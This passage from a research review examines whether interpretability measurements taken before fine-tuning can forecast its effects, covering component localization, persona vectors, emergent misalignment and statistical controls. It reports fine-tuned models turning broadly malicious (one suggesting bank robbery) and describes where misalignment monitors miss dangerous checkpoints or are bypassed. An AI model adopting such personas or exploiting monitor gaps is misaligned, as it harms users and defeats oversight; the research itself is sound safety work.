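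| Choosing a pronoun for a name | 18 | 22 | 36 |
| Indirect object identification | 20 | 22 | 32 |
| Completing a code comment | 24 | 22 | 28 |

Extrapolation finds 14 to 18 of the top 50 components, about five more on average than static localization, but it still misses about two-thirds of them. Rankings of individual weights give similar results, with average overlaps of 22.5% for static localization, 19% for probing and 32.5% for extrapolation.

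Probing does no better than static localization on this test, although it accounted for most of the gain in arithmetic accuracy. If probing improved training because it predicted the later mechanism, its overlap with that mechanism should have been higher. But the overlap tests used other tasks, and probing might predict the mechanism better for arithmetic. Still, the results give some reason to think a ranking can improve training without predicting the later mechanism well.

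The overlap figures for extrapolation also depend on information from after training, because Chen and colleagues chose K for each task by comparing the forecasts with the fully fine-tuned model. This makes the reported overlap look better than it would in a true forecast. When accuracy started near zero, as in logic and arithmetic, any K between 10 and 80 worked well. When the model already did the task well, the best values were between 0 and 10.

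A rule based on starting accuracy could avoid this problem, though it might give a lower overlap. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to predict K from the model's activations, but they again used overlap with the fully fine-tuned model as the training target. The choice of K seems to matter little for arithmetic accuracy. When the network received only first-layer activations, it predicted a K of 24.8 instead of a value above 70, and the model still reached 99.17% accuracy.

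Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds, 1% samples and values of K. Rankings of the top 50 components were similar across runs, with a rank correlation of at least 0.83, so the misses are unlikely to come mainly from an unlucky sample or choice of K.

A bigger probing run made the forecast worse. On indirect object identification, using 10% or 20% of the data gave lower overlap than using 1%, and raising the learning rate or the number of epochs also lowered it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise in the longer run and to the need for a step small enough to extrapolate. But with only one or two examples, the direction varied too much between runs to be useful.

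### Selecting attention heads by training them briefly

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) had already used a preliminary round of training to choose attention heads in *LoFiT*. They froze the model and multiplied each head's output by trainable scaling factors, which started close to one. After training these factors on at most 500 examples, they selected the 3% of heads whose factors had changed most. They then discarded the factors and trained a fixed vector to add to each selected head's output.

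The comparison covered Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B on three tasks: avoiding common misconceptions, reasoning from an edited fact, and working out family relationships. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the three models. In every row, the second stage trained the same kind of vector on the same number of heads.

| How the heads were chosen | Misconceptions | Edited facts | Family relationships | Average |
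|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| Probe accuracy in the original model | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Size of trained added vectors | 49.7 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 69.9 |
| Size of trained scaling factors | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

Choosing heads by brief training beat a random choice by four points on average. Choosing them with probes on the original model gave more than half of that improvement, so locating components before training helped somewhat here. Wang and Veitch found no advantage for probe-selected heads in the answers their model wrote. They trained a more flexible edit, which may have compensated for poorly chosen heads, whereas the effect of a fixed vector depends more on where it is added.

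Brief training doesn't always select good heads, either. When Yin and colleagues trained added vectors on every head and kept the heads with the largest vectors, the result was barely better than choosing heads at random. They suggest that scaling factors work better because these can only strengthen or weaken what a head already produces, which may limit overfitting.

They also swapped head sets between tasks. On misconceptions, heads chosen for another task lowered accuracy by as much as ten points, and in Llama 2-13B they could do worse than random heads. On family relationships, the easiest of the three tasks, using heads chosen for another task made little difference. Some tasks therefore seem to have suitable and unsuitable heads, while others can be learned in almost any heads.

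### Selecting weights from gradients alone

WAGLE skips the preliminary training and uses gradients at the starting weights. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, designed it for unlearning. They ask how the loss on the forget set would respond to a small change in one weight if the model also had to stay good at the retain set. After several approximations, weight i gets the score

score_i = θ_i g_i − (1/γ) h_i g_i

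where g_i is the gradient of the forget loss with respect to that weight, h_i is the gradient of the retain loss, and γ is a constant that sets the balance between the two terms. The first term estimates the effect of shrinking the weight. The second accounts for the adjustment needed to protect the retained knowledge. Training then updates only the weights with the largest scores, positive or negative.

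They compared this choice with random weights and with training the whole model, using questions about invented authors. Each cell gives average forgetting followed by average retained ability, both out of 1.

| Unlearning method | All weights | Random | WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on old answers | 0.516 / 0.812 | 0.495 / 0.809 | 0.535 / 0.813 |
| Treat old answers as bad examples | 0.958 / 0.562 | 0.955 / 0.423 | 0.960 / 0.619 |
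| Train the model to decline | 0.723 / 0.889 | 0.719 / 0.877 | 0.742 / 0.894 |

WAGLE beats random weights on both measures with all three methods, so it didn't improve one by worsening the other. The differences are small except in retained ability when training treats the old answers as bad examples, where the gap is nearly 0.2. Jia and colleagues tuned the share of trainable weights for each task and used values of γ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶, which makes it harder to judge how well the score would work without such tuning.

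Lee and colleagues later found that WAGLE did no better than random selection on a similar task. However, they applied its score to whole value vectors in the MLP layers, while WAGLE was designed to select individual weights throughout the model. The size of the selected unit may therefore matter here too.

On the arithmetic task in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, WAGLE reached 66.39%, above static localization and below probing. This was not WAGLE's intended use, but the ranking suggests that the training gradient helps to choose weights, and that a short training run helps more than a single gradient.

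### Why early gradients might predict later training

One theory of fine-tuning gives conditions under which the gradients at the start determine the whole result. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how strongly training on one input affects the output on another:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Here f is the model's output, θ₀ the weights before training, and ∇f the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A gradient step on x′ changes the output on x by about −η·χ·k(x, x′), where η is the learning rate and χ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on x′. In the four-weight model, k is 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 before training. With η = 0.05 and χ = −4, the predicted rise in output was 2.2 and the actual rise was 2.24.

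*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) sets out two conditions under which fitting the training answers with the kernel should give the same result as fine-tuning. Throughout training, each step must change the output by about the amount its gradient predicts, and the gradients must stay nearly the same as before training. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) uses the kernel in place of repeated fine-tuning to estimate which training examples help or harm a prediction.

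In experiments on 14 language tasks, Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel could often describe fine-tuning when a suitable prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word. The kernel did poorly without a meaningful prompt. They explain this by assuming that a sufficiently wide pretrained model could already solve the prompted task, so fine-tuning would need to change it only slightly.

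That assumption fits arithmetic in Mistral-7B badly, because the model's accuracy started near zero. More fundamentally, attribution scores depend on the model's activations and gradients, so if these hardly changed during training, the ranking of components should hardly change either. The kernel theory therefore can't by itself explain how to forecast a mechanism that moves to different components.

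The kernel may still explain why gradient-based selection helps. It is a sum over weights, so freezing a component removes that component's contribution. In the four-weight model, r and s contribute 9 of the kernel's total of 11, and p and q contribute 2. Training either pair alone can reach the target, but r and s approach it faster at first. If probing and extrapolation pick weights with large gradients, they could help a model learn more within three epochs even if they predict the final circuit poorly.

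This explanation is incomplete. Training every weight gives the largest kernel, yet it scored only 15.66% on arithmetic in the ablation. Steps that were too large may have destabilized that run. If so, speed alone doesn't distinguish a good set of weights from a bad one.

Adam, a widely used optimizer, further complicates the estimate because its early updates depend mainly on the sign of each gradient and much less on its size. Malladi and colleagues therefore derived a separate kernel for that stage. They also cite work showing that no kernel describes later Adam training in general when each step uses many examples. If the probing run used a form of Adam, as the group's earlier study did, Δθ mostly records the direction in which each weight first moved.

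### Components are not behaviour

Kernel methods predict the model's outputs after training, including on inputs outside the training set, without identifying any component. The extrapolation method of Chen and colleagues instead predicts how much each component will matter for a task whose correct answers they already have. Every answer in their datasets is a single token, such as "True" or the letter of an option, and the score measures a component's effect on that token. They acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning teaches models to write long responses, which the method doesn't yet cover.

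The ranking does not estimate how other behaviour will change. Chen and colleagues measured general abilities by testing the models after arithmetic training, and found average scores of 61.48% with their LoRA version, 59.66% with CircuitLoRA and 51.23% with WAGLE. Even a perfect list of the components that will matter would not determine the resulting behaviour, because two datasets could involve the same components and teach opposite answers, as training to 5 and to −5 can in the four-weight model.

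## Character traits: can a direction found now forecast what training data will do?

A company that plans to fine-tune a chatbot on medical conversations wants to know whether it will start lying to its users or flattering them, but the company can't tell this from a list of attention heads. Since 2025, several groups have tried to predict such changes using directions instead of components. A direction is a vector in activation space along which a trait varies, for instance from honest to dishonest answers, and it doesn't belong to any single head or MLP layer. Researchers can run the training data through the model before fine-tuning and measure how far along the direction the data lie, which they can't do with ablation.

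### Extracting a persona vector

Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced the usual procedure in *Persona Vectors*. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set it out in steps that come to this:

1. Write one prompt that brings out a trait, such as being evil, and another that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both prompts.
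3. Have a second language model score each answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard the answers that fail.
4. Average the residual-stream activations over the tokens of the remaining answers at one layer, and subtract one average from the other.

In symbols,

v = h̄(with the trait) − h̄(without the trait)

If the averages were (4, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (3, 0). An answer with activation (2.5, 7) would lie 2.5 units along this direction, because the second coordinate has no effect. Steering means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes. If steering makes the answers more evil, the direction affects behaviour rather than only correlating with it.

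### A shift after training and a score before it

A persona vector allows two measurements that are easy to confuse. The first compares the model before and after fine-tuning on a fixed set of prompts:

shift = (h̄_after − h̄_before) · v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length one. The second uses only the untrained model and the training data:

data score = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v̂

Here x is a training prompt, y is its answer in the dataset, y′ is the answer the untrained model would write, and a is the average activation over an answer's tokens.

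If a dataset's answers average 6 along a direction for flattery and the model's own answers average 2, the data score is 4. If fine-tuning then moves the model from 2 to 5, the shift is 3. If larger shifts go with larger rises in flattery across many datasets, the direction is a good monitor, but the shift can be measured only after training, so only the data score could support a forecast. A correlation between shift and flattery doesn't guarantee one between data score and flattery, since a model may not take up a pattern in proportion to its strength in the data.

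Chen, Arditi and colleagues use the shift to monitor fine-tuning. They use the data score to predict the effects of fine-tuning and to filter out risky examples. The hardest test for either measurement is data whose effect has little to do with its apparent content.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They used the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training on bad examples.

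*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) extended this to eight fields of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Every dataset of wrong answers made GPT-4o misaligned, and no dataset of correct answers did. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones, so skimming a dataset may not show how harmful it is.

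Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This second network rewrites the model's activations as sums of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million, each with its own direction. They built the dictionary from pretraining text, compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning, and took the 1,000 features whose average had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

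The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including bad ones, and that strengthening a bad character lowers the training loss by making bad advice about cars more likely, but also makes the character's other habits more likely.

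The feature's direction was already in GPT-4o before fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues identified it by looking at what fine-tuning had changed. CircuitLoRA has the same limitation for components. Wang and colleagues' feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, but these were largely the models they had used to find it.

One of their results comes closer to an early warning. They mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and fine-tuned a model on each mixture. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature had already risen at 5% bad data, when the model still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. A developer could therefore catch a problem that the tests miss, but only after training on the 5% mixture. The reading forecasts the effect of a worse dataset than the one the model was trained on.

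A monitor that tracks only the toxic persona would also miss a drop in features that help suppress misalignment. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, used the same method to find features whose activation fell during bad-advice training. The feature that fell furthest is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. However, suppressing such features in the original model often caused little misalignment.

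### Tracking directions chosen before training

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) chose seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and extracted them from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters before fine-tuning. During LoRA training, they measured each model's position along all seven directions every ten steps. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. They used four datasets to fit a predictor of the percentage of misaligned answers from the shifts along the seven directions, then tested it on three other datasets.

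| What the monitor measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the activation change, any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance. The single persona vector did well by this measure, but the plain size of the activation change did slightly better without any direction at all. A strong correlation between a persona shift and bad behaviour may therefore partly reflect how far training has moved the model in general. (The comparison flatters the plain measure a little, because Nghiem and colleagues picked its best version by the test results.)

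The full set of seven directions is more convincing. With seven random directions instead, the monitor missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and with seven for style, such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9%. Nghiem and colleagues also trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In two of the models, harmless training moved the activations 65% and 72% as far as dangerous training did. The monitor still raised false alarms on only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints, so the pattern across the seven directions provides information that distance alone doesn't.

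The monitor usually didn't detect misbehaviour in advance, though. In the 24 main test runs that became dangerous, it flagged a problem before the misbehaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The median lead was zero steps. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor, which takes few resources, to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

### Reading the data before training

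A true forecast can use only the dataset and the model as it was before fine-tuning. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines this task and reports that neither leading language models nor human annotators could effectively identify the warning signs in the data. Its method averages the model's representations of the dataset before fine-tuning and injects that average into the same model as it runs. The average acts as a steering vector, so nobody has to name a trait in advance.

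Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built the largest test so far, with over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would raise a given failure by more than harmless training does. They held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so the test included using results on weaker models to forecast the behaviour of stronger ones.

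The paper's best forecaster starts with an AI agent that reads 100 to 200 of the 1,000 training examples and writes a report. A language model then uses the report to score how strongly and how broadly the data encourage misbehaviour. A simple regression combines these scores with how often each failure usually appears and how often the target model showed it before training. This method reached an AUROC of 0.801 without measuring any activations in the target model. Leading models that were asked the question directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

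The forecaster did modestly better than a constant guess at the failure rate. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecast probabilities, was 0.134, where lower is better. About 22% of the test cases were failures, so someone who knew that rate and always forecast 22% would score about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78). The regression also relied almost entirely on how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour, so it probably predicts which datasets are generally bad better than it predicts which trait each one will produce.

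The target model's failure rate before training is a measure of its present state, and used alone it had an AUROC of 0.410, which is worse than chance. The training dataset mattered more than the model or the kind of failure. A failure rate isn't a direction, though, and Chen and colleagues couldn't test methods that need activations on the proprietary models in their set.

For a given dataset, the model before fine-tuning does seem to contain some information about the outcome. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that activations on the test prompts, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict fine-grained alignment scores after it. A developer could use this to see which questions to worry about after a particular kind of training, but not to identify which dataset is dangerous.

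Directions look most predictive when a researcher has planted one in the data. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from another model's output, even from lists of numbers that have no visible connection with the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) steered one model with a chosen vector and trained a second model on its output. The second model's activations moved towards the same vector, with a similarity above 0.5 within the first 1,000 steps of LoRA training and above 0.3 under full fine-tuning. This happened even with random vectors. Anyone who knew the vector could have predicted the direction of the change, even though the data would not look suspicious to a reader. With ordinary datasets, the vector isn't known in advance and is hard to find.

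### Changing the direction while the model trains

Even if a large shift towards evil always accompanies evil behaviour, the shift might not cause the behaviour, because bad data could cause both separately. To rule this out, researchers can keep the data fixed and interfere with the direction during training. The two well-known methods for doing this work in opposite ways.

Preventative steering, from *Persona Vectors*, adds the unwanted trait's vector to the activations throughout training and removes it afterwards. Suppose the model's activations measure 2 along the evil direction, and fitting the training answers requires 5. Ordinary training changes the weights until the activations reach about 5. If steering supplies the missing 3, weight changes that move the activations further along the direction no longer reduce the loss, and the activations return to about 2 when the steering stops.

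Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, removes the direction instead:

h ← h − (h · v̂) v̂

During training, the ablation keeps the activation's position along v̂ at zero, however the weights change. A weight change that only moves the model towards evil therefore can't lower the loss, so the model has to learn the task some other way. After training, the developer switches the ablation off.

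If either intervention leaves the model able to do the narrow task but prevents the broad misbehaviour, the direction must have affected how the training generalized. The data, prompts and number of steps were the same, so they can't explain the difference. Such a result is much stronger evidence than a correlation across datasets. Ordinary steering doesn't test this, because a vector can control a finished model's answers even if training didn't change them through that vector.

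However, this inference needs controls, because interfering with any direction might make training less effective, and a model that has learned less will usually misbehave less. The minimum controls are to repeat the intervention with a random direction at the same strength and to check that the model learned the intended task and still writes coherently. Too much preventative steering could also push the model past the training answers and teach it the opposite trait, while ablation may remove something the task needs.

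A general restraint on fine-tuning can also keep traits stable without using a trait direction. *Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths problems and measured its drift towards the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. A penalty for departing from the original model's outputs left virtually no measurable drift. The test was easy, though, because even ordinary SFT caused only modest drift on this harmless data. Freezing the safety-relevant parameters alone doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

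### Do old directions stay accurate?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. Some persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from such early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, which had since been through supervised fine-tuning and two further stages of training on preferences and rewards.

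This persistence is impressive, but it concerns steering, and successful steering doesn't prove that an old vector still measures the trait well. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated vectors in such a large space score close to 0. Steering with an old vector can work because part of it points in the right direction. Measuring with the same vector would mix the signal from that part with everything else the vector now picks up.

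Nghiem and colleagues tested readings more directly by applying monitors fitted on LoRA runs to full fine-tuning of the same models. The monitors missed more dangerous checkpoints, about 22%. Their scores still ranked the checkpoints well, but activations shifted within ten steps instead of about sixty, and the old threshold no longer fitted. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a monitor fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on the Qwen model's own runs reduced the share missed to 16.4%. Monitors also failed on models that were misaligned from the start.

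Unexpected traits pose a different problem, because a persona vector measures only the trait someone thought to extract. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) scored eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models after training on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. Wang and colleagues had seen the same in GPT-4o, where steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure can also fail to find a trait's direction in a model, even when researchers can recover it from a related fine-tuned model. Someone who has only the original model can't recover the direction that way.

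### Where in the text the trait arises

A direction has to be measured at some position in the text, and the choice of position may matter. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) separated fine-tuning's effect on how a model reads the prompt from its effect while the model writes. A transformer's KV cache stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token, and attention uses them when the model produces the next token. Loos and Eberle had the original model write its answers using the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa, for three models and 12 tasks.

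Traits mostly transferred when the original model used the fine-tuned model's cache. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did so on its own, but its rate rose to 4.8% when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt and the answer so far. Habits such as always replying in German transferred too. Skills such as extracting records into a fixed format mostly didn't, and needed the fine-tuned weights while the answer was being generated. Loos and Eberle suggest that for traits and habits, LoRA may act like learned steering, changing the model's representation of the prompt to activate behaviour the model could already produce. If so, directions should forecast traits better than they forecast new skills.

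Much of the effect came from a few positions, especially the last token before the answer and the fixed formatting around each turn. Nghiem and colleagues read their seven directions at that last token, whereas their persona vector for evil came from activations over whole answers. This might be one reason the seven directions raised fewer false alarms, although the two monitors also differed in other ways.

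Researchers can also intervene at these positions. Loos and Eberle describe a method by Zhao and colleagues (2026) that reduces the unwanted generalization by penalizing changes to the keys and values at the formatting tokens during training. They also describe a case from *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tries to prevent misalignment by blocking chosen features. Misalignment re-emerged in one model despite the defence, so training can sometimes bypass a blocked direction. Restoring the original activations at the prompt reduced the misalignment.

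Where a behaviour arises also depends on the training settings. In Qwen2.5, a LoRA model trained to answer in German at the default learning rate of 10⁻⁵ stopped doing so when given the original model's cache. One trained at 10⁻⁴ still answered in German 64% of the time. Both started from the same original model and used the same dataset, so a forecast of where a behaviour will arise would have to account for the learning rate.

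### Narrow datasets leave unusually clear traces

Most experiments on emergent misalignment train a model on a single kind of example, which may make the resulting shifts easier to detect than those from ordinary training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a model on random web text before and after fine-tuning and computed the difference in its activations over only the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data, even when the prompt was unrelated to that data.

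The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that received the results identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better. This is a powerful way to audit a finished model whose training data are secret, but it needs the fine-tuned model, so it can reveal the effects of training only after training is done.

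Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to what all the examples have in common. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the dataset mostly removed the traces, though in some cases the model was then worse at learning what it was meant to learn. A persona shift that is clear after training on 1,000 examples of bad medical advice could therefore be much weaker when the same examples are a small part of a large dataset. Half of the datasets in *Alignment Forecasting* come from general chat and instruction data, most of them with 10% to 50% bad examples mixed in, but its forecaster uses the text of the data, not persona vectors. Persona vectors need the same test on mixed data, with the scores fixed before training begins.

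## Tests that would tell guidance from coincidence

A measurement made before training can agree with the result for reasons unrelated to localization. If a researcher trains 800 located components and gets a good model, the success may come from training fewer weights, from a lucky run, or from layers where almost any component would have worked. The table lists eight tests that separate these possibilities, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

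| Test | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| Repeat the search on unchanged weights | Training moved the circuit, when a second search would have differed anyway |
| Train with several random seeds | The choice of components made the difference, when one lucky run did |
| Train random sets matched for size, type, layer and gradient norm | These components are special, when any similar set would do |
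| Compare with layer number or gradient size | Localization adds information, when a cheaper measurement gives the same answer |
| Record the prediction before training | The method predicted the result, when the researcher adjusted it afterwards |
| Freeze or revert the located components | Their changes caused the new behaviour, when they only changed at the same time |
| Transplant only their weight changes | Their changes are enough for the new behaviour, when it needs others too |
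| Include tasks where the prediction should fail | The method detects this behaviour, when it gives the same answer for any training |

### How much circuits differ when nothing has changed

Any comparison before and after fine-tuning needs a noise floor, which is the difference between two circuit searches on the same unchanged model. Méloux and colleagues measured it by bootstrap resampling, which builds new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement. Across their models and tasks, two circuits from the same weights had an average Jaccard index J of 0.561. For circuits of equal size, the share of edges in common is 2J/(1 + J), or about 72% here. Finding 72% of the old edges after fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that training changed the circuit.

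The search method's settings can affect which circuit is found even more than the prompts do. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of one search method returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the task of choosing a later year. The circuits shared only three edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086, yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

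*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how easily this noise can be mistaken for a finding. It looked for the circuit that Pythia models use to copy a sequence of words, and varied how common the words were. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, repeated searches with words of similar frequency reached an index of only 0.385. Circuits for words of different frequency had an average index of 0.366, so word frequency accounts for a difference of just 0.019. Without the repeated searches, 0.366 would have looked like strong specialization.

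The same subtraction works for fine-tuning:

change beyond noise = average J within each model − average J between the two models

It needs repeated searches of both models, because training can make the search itself more or less stable.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reduce the noise by letting many searches vote. They delete each example with probability p, search again, and repeat. A component joins the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the searches, and stays out if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method leaves it undecided. With a chosen level of confidence, the decisions then hold for any change of up to r examples, where

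r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. In GPT-2 small, the voted circuits had up to 80% fewer edges at equal or better accuracy. But the guarantee covers changes to the prompts only, so a component can pass this test and still lose its role during fine-tuning.

Part of the instability comes from cutting off the ranking at a fixed number of edges. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* avoids this by correlating the scores of all edges. It divides addition in Gemma-2-2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fall into about five groups with different circuits. A comparison before and after fine-tuning should therefore use the same mix of digit lengths both times, because a different mix could change the ranking on its own.

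### Training seeds and matched random sets

Repeating a search measures noise in the search, but training runs vary too. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points, so a lead of 2 points is unconvincing. Twenty runs per method would reduce the error to about 0.6 points. Using the same seeds for both methods, and so the same order of examples, usually reduces it further because the researcher can compare the runs in pairs.

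A random control set should match the located set in size, component types, layers and gradient norm, because running more seeds can't correct a badly chosen control. The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients over a set's weights, and it indicates how steeply the loss falls when training starts. In the invented model with output p·q + r·s, it is about 5.7 for p and q and 12 for r and s. If a random set has much smaller gradients than the located one, it may do worse in a short training run just because it learns more slowly. Sometimes no random set can match the located set's gradient norm, which means localization has mostly picked out the components with large gradients.

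Two random sets of sizes a and b, drawn from the same N components, share a × b / N of them by chance on average. In the 800-component comparison on Mistral-7B, both sets come from about 4,000 components, so random sets would share about 160. The standard deviation is about 10, so an overlap of 165 would be unremarkable, but 200 would be well above chance. Two random top-50 lists share 50 × 50 / 4,000, or about 0.6 components on average, and only about one pair in 40 shares three or more. These figures assume that the lists can draw on the whole model. If both lists come from the same 10 of the 32 layers, they draw on about 1,250 components and share two on average by chance.

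To decide whether a located set beats random ones, the researcher can train m matched random sets and count the number b that do at least as well. The permutation p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

If the located set were just another random draw, it would beat all m random sets with probability 1/(m + 1). Beating 19 random sets therefore gives only p = 0.05, however large the lead, and p = 0.01 requires beating 99. Many studies that compare training located components with training random ones use a single random set, so a win gives p = 0.5.

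A small p-value is weak evidence if the random sets used for comparison are easy to beat. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of the 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random sets of edges, which gives p ≈ 0.01. But the random edges didn't have to connect to each other, and disconnected edges can hardly copy a word. The result shows that the circuits do something, but not that the search picked the best edges.

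### Can a simpler measurement predict as well?

Layer number costs nothing to measure, and gradient size needs one backward pass. Localization is worth the trouble only if it improves on a prediction made from these. Incremental R² measures the improvement:

ΔR² = R²(simple predictors + localization) − R²(simple predictors)

where R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)². Here y is an observed outcome, such as the accuracy after training one component, ŷ is the predicted outcome and ȳ is the average. If layer number and gradient size give an R² of 0.60 and adding the localization score raises it to 0.66, then ΔR² is 0.06, or 15% of the variation that the simple predictors left unexplained. For ROME edits, where Hase and colleagues compared causal tracing with layer number, ΔR² was 0.001.

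On the data used to fit the regression, adding a predictor cannot lower R², even if the predictor is random noise. A fair test compares R² with and without the localization scores on new training runs, where a useless predictor can make the forecast worse. It also helps to shuffle the scores among components 99 times, refit the regression after each shuffle, and check whether the real scores predict better than every shuffled set.

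Pooling several models can create a correlation that exists in none of them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a circuit's relative size and its share of universal edges had a correlation of 0.96 across all five models, but the correlation within each model averaged 0.01. The pooled correlation came from differences between the models on both measures. A regression that covers more than one model should therefore include the model's identity among the simple predictors.

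### Recording the prediction before training

Localization leaves many choices open, and a researcher who has seen the result can adjust them to fit it. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) describe such choices openly in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*. They fine-tuned four models on harmful medical advice and looked for the layer where fine-tuning had changed the activations most. In the three larger models, their first measure selected the last layer, where patching would trivially reproduce the original model's answers. They switched to a measure that puts every dimension of the activations on the same scale. In Qwen3-4B, this selected layer 15, but patching there made several answers degenerate, so they used layer 13.

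That is a reasonable way to explain an existing model, but layer 15 would count as a miss if judged as a prediction. Chen and colleagues were similarly free to choose the extrapolation distance K.

A dated public record, if it is complete enough, prevents researchers from adjusting the prediction after seeing the results. It should contain the ranking, the cutoff, every tuned constant, the outcome measure, and the size and direction of the expected change. It should also state what result would count as failure, because the prediction "these components will matter" would be true to some degree for almost any set.

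### Freezing, reverting and transplanting weights

The next three tests intervene on the weight changes themselves. A researcher can freeze the located components and train everything else. Or the researcher can train freely and then revert the located components to their old values:

θ_reverted = θ_after − M ⊙ (θ_after − θ_before)

where M is the mask that marks the located weights. Transplanting does the opposite and adds only the located changes to the original model:

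θ_transplanted = θ_before + M ⊙ (θ_after − θ_before)

The table applies all three to p and q in the invented model, after training to an output of 5.

| Procedure | p·q contributes | r·s contributes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | 1.90 | 3.10 | 5 |
| Training with p and q frozen | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Free training, then reverting p and q | 1 | 3.10 | 4.10 |
| Transplanting only the changes in p and q | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 |

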